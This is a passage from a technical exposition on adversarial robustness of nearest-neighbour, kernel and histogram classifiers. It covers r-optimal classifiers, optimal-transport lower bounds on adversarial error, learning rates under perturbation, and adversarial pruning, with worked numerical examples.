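The boundary shifts towards the −1 class because the +1 class is packed into half the length and so supplies more voters per unit of distance. With q = 0.3, the boundary is at 0.4125 and the −1 inputs below 0.5125 are vulnerable at r = 0.1, which lowers the astuteness to 0.9875. When q is 0.2 or less, the rule is perfectly astute at this radius. As q tends to zero, the boundary approaches the midpoint of the gap.

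### Kernels that decay fast enough, and never reach zero

For kernel classifiers, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri require h to tend to zero and the kernel to satisfy

K(cu)/K(u) → 0 as u → ∞, for every c > 1.

The condition means that a training point farther away by any fixed factor eventually has a negligible vote compared with the nearer one. Kernels that decay faster than any inverse polynomial, like the Gaussian, typically meet it. The quantity nh^d need not tend to infinity, as it must for universal consistency.

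Suppose that in the two-interval example the adversary moves an input from 0.25 to 0.35. The nearest +1 points are then about 0.1 away and the nearest −1 points about 0.15 away. With a Gaussian kernel and h = 0.02, a vote from 0.15 away is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ times as strong as a vote from 0.1 away. With the kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u²), the ratio is 0.45, and it tends to 4/9 as h shrinks. Votes at different distances therefore remain comparable however small h becomes, and a large class can outvote a closer one.

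For the distribution with inputs at −1 and +1, the kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u²) with a very small h gives each vote a weight proportional to one over the squared distance. The +1 class has nine times as many votes, so the classifier predicts +1 wherever that class is less than three times as far away as the −1 class. An adversary can therefore change the prediction for the input −1 by moving it just over 0.5, although the classes are separated at every radius below 1. This kernel is universally consistent in one dimension when h → 0 and nh → ∞, so the same failure can occur without an artificial cap.

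Fast decay is not enough for robustness if the kernel reaches zero. The window kernel, which gives equal votes to the training points within h and none to the rest, is also universally consistent under those conditions. But once h is smaller than the gap, parts of the gap have no training points within h, and the classifier assigns them a default label, as a histogram does in an empty cell. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri exclude this case by requiring K to be positive everywhere. The table compares the learners on the two-point distribution as n grows and h shrinks, with −1 as the default label.

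| Learner | Limiting accuracy | Shortest move that changes a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian kernel | 1 | 1 |
| Kernel 1/(1 + u²) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian kernel, distance capped at 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Window kernel | 1 | 0 |

All five learners have the same accuracy, so an ordinary test set would not distinguish them. The decay condition is sufficient, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri leave open exactly which kernels are r-consistent on separated data.

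### The half-moon experiment

To see whether these limits matter at finite sample sizes, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri compared the 1-nearest neighbour rule with the histogram rule on half-moons, a standard synthetic dataset. Each class is a half-circle in the plane, and the two half-circles interlock. In the noiseless version, every input lies exactly on its curve and the data are 0.1-separated. (A noisy version, in which the classes overlap, requires pruning first.)

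They trained both rules on samples of increasing size and measured astuteness on test inputs, with perturbations of up to 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. They could find the nearest adversarial example exactly for both rules, so the results do not depend on the strength of a particular attack. The histogram's cells are squares, so it is enough to check whether any square with the wrong label comes within 0.1 of the input.

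The astuteness of the 1-nearest neighbour rule approached 1 as the training set grew, while that of the histogram rule approached 0.5. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri attribute the histogram rule's result to its shrinking cells. With more data, the squares around the +1 curve become smaller, and the empty squares next to them have the default label −1. Plots of the histogram trained on 500 and 3,000 points show this.

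The loss is greater than in the two-interval example, where only the +1 inputs near the upper end of their interval were vulnerable. Here the classes are curves, which have no interior in the plane, so once the squares are small enough, every +1 input is within 0.1 of an empty square. The −1 inputs are safe because the empty squares around them have the right label. They make up half of the inputs, which matches the measured 0.5.

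Two-dimensional synthetic data work well for testing this mechanism because the separation is known and a few thousand points cover the curves densely. But they cannot show how much data a learner needs in high dimensions. If inputs were spread over the whole unit cube, a learner would need at least 5^d training points to have one within 0.1 of every input in the ℓ∞ norm. That is 25 points in two dimensions and nearly ten million in ten.

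A nearest neighbour rule may need far fewer, since its robustness depends on the difference between two distances, and both can be large. Hagai and Weiss tested the rule on 135 problems, each with two classes of images from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They compared it with TRADES, which trains a neural network on perturbed images. The 1-nearest neighbour rule had higher astuteness when averaged over several kinds of attack. The averaging matters because TRADES trains a network against perturbations in one chosen norm, while the guarantee for nearest neighbours covers small perturbations in any norm.

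## The most accurate classifier under perturbations of size r

For well-separated classes, the best possible astuteness is 1. When inputs with different labels come within 2r of each other, no classifier can be correct on all of them under every perturbation of size up to r. Yang and colleagues call a classifier r-optimal if it minimizes the probability of drawing an input where it fails this requirement. Other papers call it the adversarial Bayes classifier. It is a better target than the Bayes optimal classifier g for a learner that faces an adversary.

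### Two regions at least 2r apart

The astuteness of a classifier depends only on S₊, the set of inputs where it predicts +1 everywhere within r, and S₋, the corresponding set for −1. Yang and colleagues therefore choose the two sets first. Of all pairs of sets at least 2r apart, they choose one that maximises the probability that an input lies in S₊ with the label +1 or in S₋ with the label −1. They then define a classifier that predicts +1 within r of S₊ and −1 within r of S₋.

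The r-optimal classifier predicts +1 within r of S₊ and −1 within r of S₋. Its labels everywhere else are arbitrary. The proof that no classifier is more astute has three steps. It omits inputs exactly r away from a change of label.

1. Take any classifier f and its own sets S₊ and S₋. If a point of S₊ and a point of S₋ were less than 2r apart, their midpoint would be within r of both, and f would have to give it both labels. So the sets of f are at least 2r apart, and the astuteness of f is at most the maximum above.
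2. The r-optimal classifier predicts +1 throughout the ball of radius r around every point of the chosen S₊, and −1 around every point of the chosen S₋. Its astuteness is therefore at least the maximum.
3. By the first step it is also at most the maximum, so it equals the maximum.

When r = 0, the sets only have to be disjoint. We can then put each x in S₊ if η(x) ≥ 1/2 and in S₋ otherwise, which gives g. When r is positive, we can no longer decide one point at a time, because putting x in S₊ keeps every point within 2r of x out of S₋.

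The result can differ greatly from g. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, the coordinate x₁ equals the label with probability p = 0.95, and 900 weak features have mean 0.1 times the label. As before, let u be a classifier's error rate on unaltered examples where x₁ matches the label, and v its error rate on the others. Its accuracy is 1 − pu − (1 − p)v, and its accuracy under their attack is pv + (1 − p)u. Astuteness is at most the smaller of the two. Their average, with weights p and 1 − p, is p − (2p − 1)u, which is at most p, so astuteness is also at most p. The classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ reaches this limit, so it is r-optimal for every r from 0.2 up to 1. Its accuracy is 0.95, while g has an accuracy of 0.9995 and almost no astuteness.

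### A threshold that gives way to a constant

In the running example, a classifier with its threshold at t is robustly correct on the +1 inputs above t + r and the −1 inputs below t − r. If we raise t slightly, we lose inputs near t + r, which are labeled +1 with probability t + r, and gain inputs near t − r, which are labeled −1 with probability 1 − t + r. The loss and the gain are equal at t = 1/2 for any r, so the best threshold against the adversary is the one g already uses.

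The astuteness of this threshold, 3/4 − r − r², falls to the constant classifier's 1/2 at

r = (√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.207.

Below this radius the threshold at 1/2 is r-optimal, and above it a constant classifier is. The switch is abrupt. At r = 0.21 the constant classifier's astuteness is less than half a percentage point higher than the threshold's, but its ordinary accuracy is 25 points lower.

This comparison leaves out classifiers that change their label several times. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, gives conditions that cover them when the inputs are one-dimensional and have a density. Let p₊(x) be the density of the inputs times η(x), and p₋(x) the density times 1 − η(x). If an r-optimal classifier changes from −1 to +1 at a point a, then, where the densities are smooth,

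p₊(a + r) = p₋(a − r), and p₊ has at least as large a slope at a + r as p₋ has at a − r.

For a change from +1 to −1, the two densities swap roles. In the running example, p₊(x) = x and p₋(x) = 1 − x, so both equations have the single solution 1/2. Since p₊ has slope 1 and p₋ has slope −1, the classifier can change from −1 to +1 there but not from +1 to −1. The only remaining candidates are the threshold classifier at 1/2 and the two constant classifiers.

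Frank also proves that the number of intervals in an r-optimal classifier cannot increase as r grows, provided that the inputs fill an interval and the labels are almost nowhere certain. The oscillating η from earlier is an extreme case. There g has 40 intervals, and its astuteness at r = 0.1 is zero. Around each change of label, the adversary can change the prediction for any input in a stretch of length 2r, and a constant classifier would have been right on half of that stretch. Even a well-placed change of label gains much less accuracy than it loses this way, so the constant classifier is r-optimal.

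### Matching one class with the other

A different argument, from the adversary's side, shows how much astuteness any classifier can have. If a +1 input and a −1 input are at most 2r apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where a classifier must get one of them wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this into an exact formula for two equally likely classes. Let M be the largest share of the +1 class that we can match with an equal share of the −1 class so that the two inputs in every pair are at most 2r apart. Then

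least adversarial error = M/2, and best astuteness = 1 − M/2.

In terms of optimal transport, which studies how to turn one distribution into another at minimum cost, a pair has cost 0 if its two balls of radius r intersect and cost 1 otherwise. The minimum cost of transporting one class to the other is then 1 − M.

The midpoint argument shows that the error is at least M/2, and a duality theorem shows that some classifier achieves this bound. For finitely many inputs, the duality theorem amounts to the König–Egerváry theorem on graphs. In this graph, an edge joins two inputs of different classes if they are at most 2r apart. The largest number of edges that share no endpoint equals the smallest number of inputs that together touch every edge. If we accept errors on those inputs, any two remaining inputs of different classes are more than 2r apart, so a classifier can be robustly correct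 on all the remaining inputs. Adversarial pruning applies the same idea to a training set. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives a similar transport formula and computes the best attack by this kind of matching.

In the running example, the inputs labelled +1 have density 2x and those labelled −1 have density 2(1 − x). For r = 0.1, an explicit matching confirms that no classifier beats an astuteness of 0.64:

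1. The +1 inputs below 0.6 make up 36% of their class. Match those between 0.2 and 0.6 with −1 inputs that lie 0.2 to their left, and those below 0.2 with −1 inputs in the same place.
2. This uses only −1 inputs below 0.4. At a point y the first group needs a density of 2(y + 0.2), and below 0.2 the second group needs another 2y. The −1 class has 2(1 − y), which is enough throughout.
3. By symmetry, we can match all the −1 inputs above 0.4 with +1 inputs above 0.6. The two matchings have no inputs in common, so M is at least 0.72, and the astuteness of any classifier is at most 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The threshold at 1/2 attains this.

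The matching also explains the radius of 0.207. A fraction u of the +1 class lies below √u, and the same fraction of the −1 class lies below 1 − √(1 − u). If we match inputs at equal fractions, the distance within a pair is √u + √(1 − u) − 1, which is largest at u = 1/2, where it equals √2 − 1. Once r reaches half of that, about 0.207, every input has a partner within 2r, so M is 1 and no classifier does better than random guessing. For smaller r, a complete matching is impossible, because in one dimension matching at equal fractions makes the largest distance within a pair as small as possible.

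A more general theorem covers classes of unequal probability. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) credits it to Pydi and Jog. In this theorem, the adversary first moves the inputs of each class by up to r, and the classifier is then Bayes optimal for the moved data. The largest Bayes error the adversary can create this way equals the lowest adversarial error any classifier can achieve, so the error is the same whether the adversary or the classifier commits first.

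### Gaussian classes and image data

Bhagoji and colleagues derive the r-optimal classifier for two equally likely Gaussian classes with opposite means and the same covariance. It is linear, and it can depend on r. If the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1 and the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of r, each coordinate's weight is its mean shrunk towards zero by r, stopping at zero. The best astuteness is Φ(s), where s is the Euclidean length of the shrunken mean vector. A coordinate whose mean is within r of zero gets no weight, because the adversary can cancel or reverse that mean.

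Earlier, all the coordinates had the same mean, so shrinking left their relative weights unchanged, and g was r-optimal until r reached the mean. Now suppose the +1 class has mean 2 in one coordinate and mean 0.1 in 900 others.

| r | Astuteness of g | Astuteness of the r-optimal classifier | Accuracy of the r-optimal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| 0.05 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.9997 |
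| 0.1 | 0.854 | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.964 | 0.977 |

For r ≥ 0.1, the r-optimal classifier uses only the strong coordinate. This lowers ordinary accuracy by 2.3 percentage points but raises astuteness at r = 0.2 from 7% to 96%.

The transport formula requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions, so Bhagoji and colleagues also applied it to images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They found that the gap between the least possible error and the error of the best robustly trained networks of 2019 grew with the perturbation radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap may come from using finite samples. The best classifier for a sample is chosen to fit that sample, so its error there is, on average, no higher than the least error on the full distribution. In high dimension, where few sampled images lie close together, it could be much lower.

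### Does an r-optimal classifier exist?

The definition assumes that some pair of sets attains the maximum. With infinitely many sets to choose from, classifiers might get arbitrarily close to the best astuteness without any of them reaching it. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) proves that an r-optimal classifier exists for any norm if at least one of the two classes has a density. The corrected version adds this density condition, which was missing from the first published version, and repairs a definition that had led to an error in the theorem.

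Their proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose astuteness approaches the best value and extracts a limit from it. The points from which the adversary can reach the +1 region form a union of balls of radius r, and the boundary of such a union has zero volume. This regularity guarantees a convergent subsequence, which a sequence of arbitrary sets may not have. The limit's astuteness is at least the value that the sequence approaches.

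They also show that in some r-optimal classifier, every point labelled +1 lies in a ball of radius r labelled +1 throughout. If part of the +1 region is too thin to hold such a ball, the adversary can move every input in that part to a point labelled −1. Relabelling it −1 therefore doesn't reduce accuracy under these perturbations, and it may protect nearby −1 inputs.

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) credits Bungert and colleagues with proving that an optimal classifier exists against an adversary who can move inputs by any distance strictly below r. Excluding the distance r itself avoids technical problems about which sets have a well-defined probability. According to Frank, later work has shown that an r-optimal classifier also always exists for the usual adversary, who can move inputs by exactly r as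 well.

### Equally astute classifiers can differ in accuracy

Two Bayes optimal classifiers can disagree only where η = 1/2 or on a set of inputs with probability zero, so they have the same accuracy. Two r-optimal classifiers have the same astuteness, but their ordinary accuracy can differ.

Suppose the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and η is 1/4 for inputs up to 0 and 3/4 for inputs above 0. For r up to 1/3, Frank shows that every threshold between −r and r is r-optimal. Moving the threshold within this range loses safe inputs on one side but gains as many equally predictable ones on the other, so astuteness stays at ¾(1 − r). Accuracy falls as the threshold moves away from 0. At r = 0.2, all these thresholds have an astuteness of 0.6, but accuracy is 0.75 with the threshold at 0 and 0.70 with the threshold at 0.2.

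In another of Frank's examples, inputs between −1/4 and 1/4 have the label −1 and a density of 1/5, and the remaining inputs in [−1, 1] have the label +1 and a density of 3/5. At r = 0.15 the −1 region is too narrow to defend, and predicting +1 everywhere is r-optimal with an astuteness of 0.9. But we can predict −1 between −0.1 and 0.1 without making any +1 input vulnerable. Astuteness is still 0.9, while accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.94. (The paper's formula makes this difference four times as large, which would be more than the whole probability of the −1 class.)

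Frank distinguishes these two kinds of non-uniqueness. Two r-optimal classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if, wherever they disagree, we can pick either label at each point and the result is still r-optimal. The classifiers in the second example are equivalent in this sense, since the labels between −0.1 and 0.1 have no effect on astuteness. Those in the first are not, because alternating between the labels of two thresholds makes many more inputs vulnerable. If the inputs have a density, all r-optimal classifiers are equivalent exactly when they all lose the same share of −1 inputs to the adversary. In the running example, this condition holds below r = 0.207. Above that, it fails because one constant classifier loses every −1 input and the other loses none.

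The distinction matters for adversarial training, which fits a classifier to inputs perturbed by an attack. The number of adversarial errors is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother substitute, usually a convex loss. When there is no adversary, minimising a standard convex loss also brings the error rate down to R*. Frank reports that, for data with a density, minimising the adversarial version of the loss also minimises the adversarial error rate if and only if the r-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

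Minimizing a convex loss can fail, for example, when both classes are uniform on [−r, r]. Consider a classifier that predicts the sign of a score equal to −1/n at 0 and 1/n everywhere else. As n grows, its convex loss approaches the minimum. But the adversary can reach both signs from every input, so the classifier's astuteness is 0, while a constant classifier's is 0.5. In the running example, convex losses are therefore a reliable substitute only when r is below 0.207.

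A hard limit on the adversary's reach also means that a tiny shift in the data can abruptly change the least adversarial error. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally likely classes at single points just close enough for the adversary to bring together, so the least adversarial error is 2/3. If one class moves even slightly farther away, the error drops to 1/3. They replace the limit with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance, such as (distance/r)² for each move. With this penalty, the robust classifier for two classes with densities and connected supports is unique except in one degenerate case.

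### How far the r-optimal classifier lies from g

In one dimension, the boundary points of the two classifiers are often close together. Frank proves that if the inputs are uniform on an interval and η is continuous and crosses 1/2 finitely often, there is an r-optimal classifier whose every label change is within r of a point where η = 1/2. If instead the labels are certain and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on an interval, there is an r-optimal classifier whose every label change is within r of one of g's. These results do not guarantee that the r-optimal classifier has a label change near each of g's, since a constant classifier has no label changes and so would satisfy both conclusions.

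If the r-optimal classifier and g each label m intervals +1, their corresponding endpoints are within r of each other, and p₊ and p₋ are at most K, then the r-optimal classifier is at most 4rmK less accurate than g.

The boundary can also move by more than r. Suppose the classes are equally likely and both Gaussian with mean 0, with standard deviation 1 for the +1 class and 2 for the −1 class. The Bayes optimal classifier predicts +1 between −1.36 and 1.36. At r = 0.5, Frank's formula for the r-optimal classifier gives an interval from −2.35 to 2.35, so each end moves by about 2r. This lowers accuracy from 0.66 to 0.61 and raises astuteness from 0.48 to 0.54.

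Morris and colleagues bound the distance in any dimension. They measure how far a point of one classifier's +1 region can be from the other's, within a bounded part of the space. For a fixed distribution, this distance is at most a constant times

- √r if the boundary of g may have corners, and
- r if the boundary is smooth.

Both bounds require the class densities to be continuous and never both zero at the same point. They also require that, near the boundary of g, the difference between the densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

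A rough calculation in two dimensions shows where the two rates come from. The adversary's gain is roughly proportional to r times the length of the boundary, so a shorter boundary is safer. Suppose g has a corner and we cut it off at a distance D. This shortens the boundary in proportion to D, which raises astuteness by order rD. It also mislabels an area of order D², where the class densities differ by order D, which lowers astuteness by order D³. Cutting further increases astuteness overall until D is of order √r. On a smooth curved boundary, moving a stretch by D changes its length in proportion to D times its curvature. The gain is again of order rD, but the loss is of order D² because the whole stretch moves, so the best D is of order r.

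Neither rate depends on the dimension d. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order r^(1/(d+2)). For r = 0.01 and d = 100, r^(1/(d+2)) is 0.96, while √r is 0.1. The constant still depends on the distribution, and in the smooth case it typically grows in proportion to d. The oscillating example doesn't contradict the theorem, because its distribution changes with r.

Morris and colleagues extend the result to a classifier that minimises adversarial errors on a finite sample. Up to constants and logarithms, the guarantee requires about r^(−3d/2) examples for the √r bound and slightly more than r^(−2d) for the other bound. At r = 0.1, r^(−2d) is a million in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. They think that about r^(−d) examples should be enough, but even that is ten billion in ten dimensions at the same r.

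As r tends to zero, an adversary can also break ties between Bayes optimal classifiers. Morris and colleagues cite a proof by Bungert and Stinson that r-optimal classifiers then converge to a Bayes optimal classifier with the shortest boundary. In the variant of the running example with a gap, this favours a classifier that changes label once, inside the gap, over the reversed labelling, which also changes at both edges. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves similarly that, for a class of neural networks, adversarial training selects a Bayes classifier that varies little where inputs are common.

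### What the adversary adds to the cost of learning

A learner with n examples falls short of the Bayes accuracy both because its sample is finite and because the adversary can move its inputs. Zhang and colleagues calculate the size of both losses for the best possible learner on the hardest distribution. The inputs fill the unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero. The smoothness of η is β, so for β ≤ 1 it changes by at most a constant times distance^β. Inputs with η within t of 1/2 have a total probability of at most a constant times t^α. (Chaudhuri and Dasgupta used α for smoothness and β for this margin.) If αβ is below 1, the adversarial excess risk is of order

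n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the usual rate without an adversary. The second remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. If αβ is above 1, the second term is of order r. It is also of order r in the running example, where α and β are both 1 and the r-optimal classifier has an excess of r + r² up to r = 0.207. The first term there is n^(−2/3), which is 0.0001 for a million examples, ignoring constants, so at any radius well above 0.0001 more data would hardly help.

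If η is smoother in some directions than in others, the first term depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions, but the second depends only on the least smooth direction. This is because the adversary can choose to perturb inputs in that direction, where the labels change most abruptly.

The second term comes from places where η crosses 1/2 only briefly. Suppose η dips below 1/2 over a stretch of width h, to a depth of order h^β. A classifier that ignores the dip loses accuracy of order h^(β+1). A classifier that follows the dip changes label twice, and so loses accuracy of order r to the adversary. The worst dips for the learner are those where these two losses are of the same order, which happens when h is about r^(1/(β+1)).

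One of their simulations has two such dips. The inputs are uniform on [0,1], and η rises through 1/2 at x = 1/4, then falls below 1/2 again on two stretches about 0.1 wide, centred at 1/2 and 3/4. A direct calculation shows that ignoring the first dip lowers accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. At r = 0.08, following it makes about 26% of inputs vulnerable, which adds at least 13 percentage points to the adversarial excess risk. Zhang and colleagues trained a range of classifiers on 3,000 examples and picked the most robust one at each permitted loss of accuracy. As the permitted loss increased, the adversarial excess risk stayed level at first, then fell, then levelled off again.

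### When the best ordinary rate rules out the best adversarial rate

Their theory predicts this three-part curve for β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. Let e be the largest ordinary excess risk we allow a learner on any distribution in the class. It cannot be smaller than the usual rate for n examples. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, the adversary's contribution to the excess risk is of order

- r^(1/2) if e is at most r^(3/2),
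- r/e^(1/3) if e is between r^(3/2) and r^(3/4), and
- r^(3/4) if e is larger.

At r = 0.01, with constants ignored, the curve runs as follows.

| Permitted loss of ordinary accuracy | Adversary's contribution |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.100 |
| 0.003 | 0.069 |
| 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

To achieve the best ordinary rate, a learner has to follow every dip that its data reveal. As n grows, it can detect narrower dips, including many that are not worth following when an adversary can perturb the inputs. For smoothness β in every direction, Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner with the best ordinary rate over the whole class cannot also have the best adversarial rate when r shrinks more slowly than n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)). This result concerns worst cases. In the running example, there is no trade-off below r = 0.207, because the same threshold gives the best ordinary and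 adversarial accuracy.

The conflict can also be mild. In one dimension, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2), the best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), while a learner with the best ordinary rate can only achieve order n^(−1/3). Both tend to zero, and their ratio grows as n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

We know neither α nor β in practice, so we cannot calculate the right amount of smoothing in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead fit classifiers with many cell widths and keep the one with the fewest adversarial errors on held-out data. They prove that this method attains the best adversarial rate under slightly stronger conditions. In a simulation with 400 examples, they compared this method with choosing the width by ordinary held-out errors. Choosing by adversarial errors gave a lower adversarial excess risk, by a margin that grew with r, and the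 ordinary excess risk rose only modestly.

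## Removing training points to reach the robust limit

On well-separated classes, the 1-nearest neighbour rule becomes robust as the sample grows. For other data, Yang and colleagues propose adversarial pruning, which makes the classes well separated by deleting the fewest training points needed to leave all differently labelled points more than 2r apart. Any local learner can then be trained as usual on the pruned data.

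### Finding the fewest points to delete

The procedure treats the training points as the vertices of a graph.

1. Join two points by an edge if they have different labels and are at most 2r apart.
2. Find a minimum vertex cover, which is a smallest set of points that includes at least one end of every edge.
3. Delete those points and train the learner on the rest.

Suppose the running example produced eight training points, labelled −1 at 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.64, and +1 at 0.32, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.90. With r = 0.05, an edge joins any two differently labelled points that are at most 0.1 apart. The point at 0.32 has edges to 0.25 and 0.40, and the point at 0.64 has edges to 0.58 and 0.71. Deleting 0.32 and 0.64 removes all four edges. Deleting only one point would not be enough, because the edges 0.25–0.32 and 0.58–0.64 share no point.

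Before pruning, the 1-nearest neighbour rule changes its label at 0.285, 0.36, 0.49, 0.61 and 0.675. Its accuracy is 0.705 and its astuteness at r = 0.05 is 0.47. After pruning, it changes its label only at 0.49. Its accuracy rises to 0.75 and its astuteness to 0.697, just below the best possible value of 0.6975. Most samples of eight points would give worse results.

With two classes, the König–Egerváry theorem applies again, so the smallest cover has as many points as the largest matching (a set of edges with no points in common) has edges. To construct the cover from the matching, we start at every unmatched −1 point, follow edges to +1 points, return along matched edges to −1 points, and repeat until we reach no new points. The cover consists of the +1 points we reached and the −1 points we did not reach.

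In the example, the matching pairs 0.25 with 0.32 and 0.58 with 0.64, which leaves the −1 points at 0.10 and 0.40 unmatched. From 0.40 we reach 0.32 and then 0.25. The cover therefore consists of 0.32, which we reached, and 0.64, which we did not reach. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds a largest matching in time proportional to m√n for n points and m edges.

With three or more classes, the theorem fails. Three points with three different labels, all within 2r of one another, form a triangle. Its largest matching has one edge, but we have to delete two points. Finding a minimum vertex cover is NP-hard with three or more classes, so no known algorithm is fast on every large dataset. Knowing that the graph comes from distances between points does not make the problem easier in general. Any graph whose vertices fall into three groups with no edges inside a group could come from data with three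 classes, because we can put joined points 2r apart and all other pairs 3r apart without violating the triangle inequality. The cover problem is NP-hard for such graphs.

A greedy method is fast for any number of classes. It picks an edge, deletes both ends, and repeats until no edges remain. Every cover needs at least one end of each picked edge, so the greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary. In the example, it deletes four points instead of two, which can move the label boundary from 0.49 to 0.555. The remaining points are still well separated, so the main risk of the extra deletions is that they may reduce accuracy.

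### An earlier rule that protects confident labels

Wang and colleagues had already considered keeping the largest separated subset, but rejected it as unstable even for large samples. For example, suppose r = 0.05 and five points in a row, each 0.09 from the next, have the labels −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1. The minimum cover is the two +1 points, so pruning removes them and the whole stretch is labelled −1. If we add a +1 point at each end with the same spacing, the minimum cover becomes the three −1 points, and the whole stretch is labelled +1.

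Their rule therefore decides first which points must stay.

1. For each training point, take a vote among its k = 3 ln(2n/δ)/Δ² nearest training points. If the share of +1 labels is more than Δ away from 1/2, the majority label is the point's confident label.
2. Protect a training point if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within 2r has that same confident label.
3. Keep the largest separated subset that contains all the protected points, and run the 1-nearest neighbour rule on it.

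Two protected points with different labels cannot be within 2r of each other, so step 3 is always possible. Wang and colleagues set Δ = 0.45 and δ = 0.1 in their experiments. With 2,000 training points, this makes k 157, and a confident label requires more than 95% of those neighbours to agree.

Their guarantee covers an input x if η stays more than Δ from 1/2, on the same side, around every point within 2r + τ of x, and there are enough data within the small distance τ of x. The robustness radius at x is then at least about r. (The printed theorem gives almost 2r, but its proof checks only perturbations up to τ. The triangle inequality gives r − τ.)

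The guarantee thus applies only where the Bayes optimal classifier g is robust. For the oscillating η, g is robust nowhere, so the guarantee covers no inputs. Adversarial pruning approximates the r-optimal classifier instead. It keeps as many training points as it can while leaving the +1 and −1 points more than 2r apart, just as the r-optimal classifier chooses the most probable +1 and −1 regions separated by the same distance.

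Wang and colleagues tested their rule on noisy half-moons, on handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, and on predicting from seven measurements whether an abalone is older than 10.5 years. On the half-moons and the abalone data, their rule withstood white-box attacks better than the ordinary 1-nearest neighbour rule and versions of that rule trained on attacked examples, at every attack radius. On the digits, with only 2,000 training images of 784 pixels each, it was slightly less accurate than the others at small radii and more accurate at large ones.

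Attacks designed using a substitute neural network were weak against all the nearest neighbour rules. These attacks brighten many pixels that are dark in both 1s and 7s. This moves the image away from the training images of both digits, so its nearest neighbour often stays the same.

### Why pruned learners approach the best astuteness

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that adversarial pruning followed by k-nearest neighbours is r-consistent for every distribution, provided that k/n → 0. The same holds for pruning followed by a kernel classifier that meets the conditions given earlier for separated classes, such as one with a Gaussian kernel and h → 0.

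Both results again depend on uniform locality, now for the learner trained on the pruned sample. The remaining training points are well separated even when the distribution is not, so the average is over them instead of fresh inputs.

The proof has three steps.

1. No classifier can be astute at two differently labelled training points within 2r of each other. If m of the n points remain after pruning, m/n is therefore the highest astuteness any classifier can have on the training sample. On a large sample, the r-optimal classifier is about as astute as on the full distribution, so m/n is at least roughly the best possible astuteness.
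2. The remaining points are well separated. By the earlier argument for separated classes, the learner is astute at radius r − γ at nearly all of them.
3. To extend this to fresh inputs, cover nearly all the probability with finitely many balls of radius γ. Any input in a ball is within 2γ of a training point in the same ball, so it inherits that point's prediction and a robustness radius of at least r − 3γ. With enough data, the share of each label in every union of these balls is close to its true probability. The learner's astuteness on fresh inputs is therefore close to m/n, and we can make γ as small as we like.

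Pruning never removes more than half of the sample, because keeping only the larger class is always an option. So if k/n tends to zero, k/m does too.

The effect is clearest for k = 1. In the earlier example with η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, 10,000 training points and r = 0.01, the ordinary rule's astuteness was practically zero. A typical point labeled −1 has about 360 points labeled +1 within 0.02 of it, so the way to remove every edge with the fewest deletions is to delete all of the roughly 1,000 points labeled −1. The pruned rule then predicts +1 everywhere, and its astuteness is 0.9, the best possible.

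Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested this on half-moons with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08, which makes the classes overlap. They pruned at r = 0.1 and measured astuteness at 0.09, to allow for the small gap in the definition of r-consistency. As the sample grew, astuteness approached 0.8 for the 1-nearest neighbour rule and 0.7 for the histogram rule. The theorem covers only the nearest neighbour rule, so 0.8 is an estimate of the best possible astuteness. The histogram rule did better than on the noiseless half-moons, where it approached 0.5, probably because noise spreads the +1 class over an area, so some +1 inputs have no empty cells nearby.

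### Computing the robustness radius exactly

For the 1-nearest neighbour rule, we can measure the effect of pruning without relying on the strength of an attack, because the robustness radius at x is the distance to the nearest region, or cell, with a different label. A position z is in the cell of training point xᵢ if it is at least as close to xᵢ as to any other training point xⱼ. With Euclidean distance, squaring both sides of this condition cancels the term ‖z‖² and leaves

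2(xⱼ − xᵢ)·z ≤ ‖xⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖²,

which is linear in z. Each cell is defined by n − 1 such inequalities. To find the point of the cell nearest to an input x in the ℓ∞ norm, we minimise t subject to these inequalities and the requirement that no coordinate of z differs from that of x by more than t. This is a linear program with d + 1 variables, which standard software solves quickly. For the Euclidean norm it is a quadratic program.

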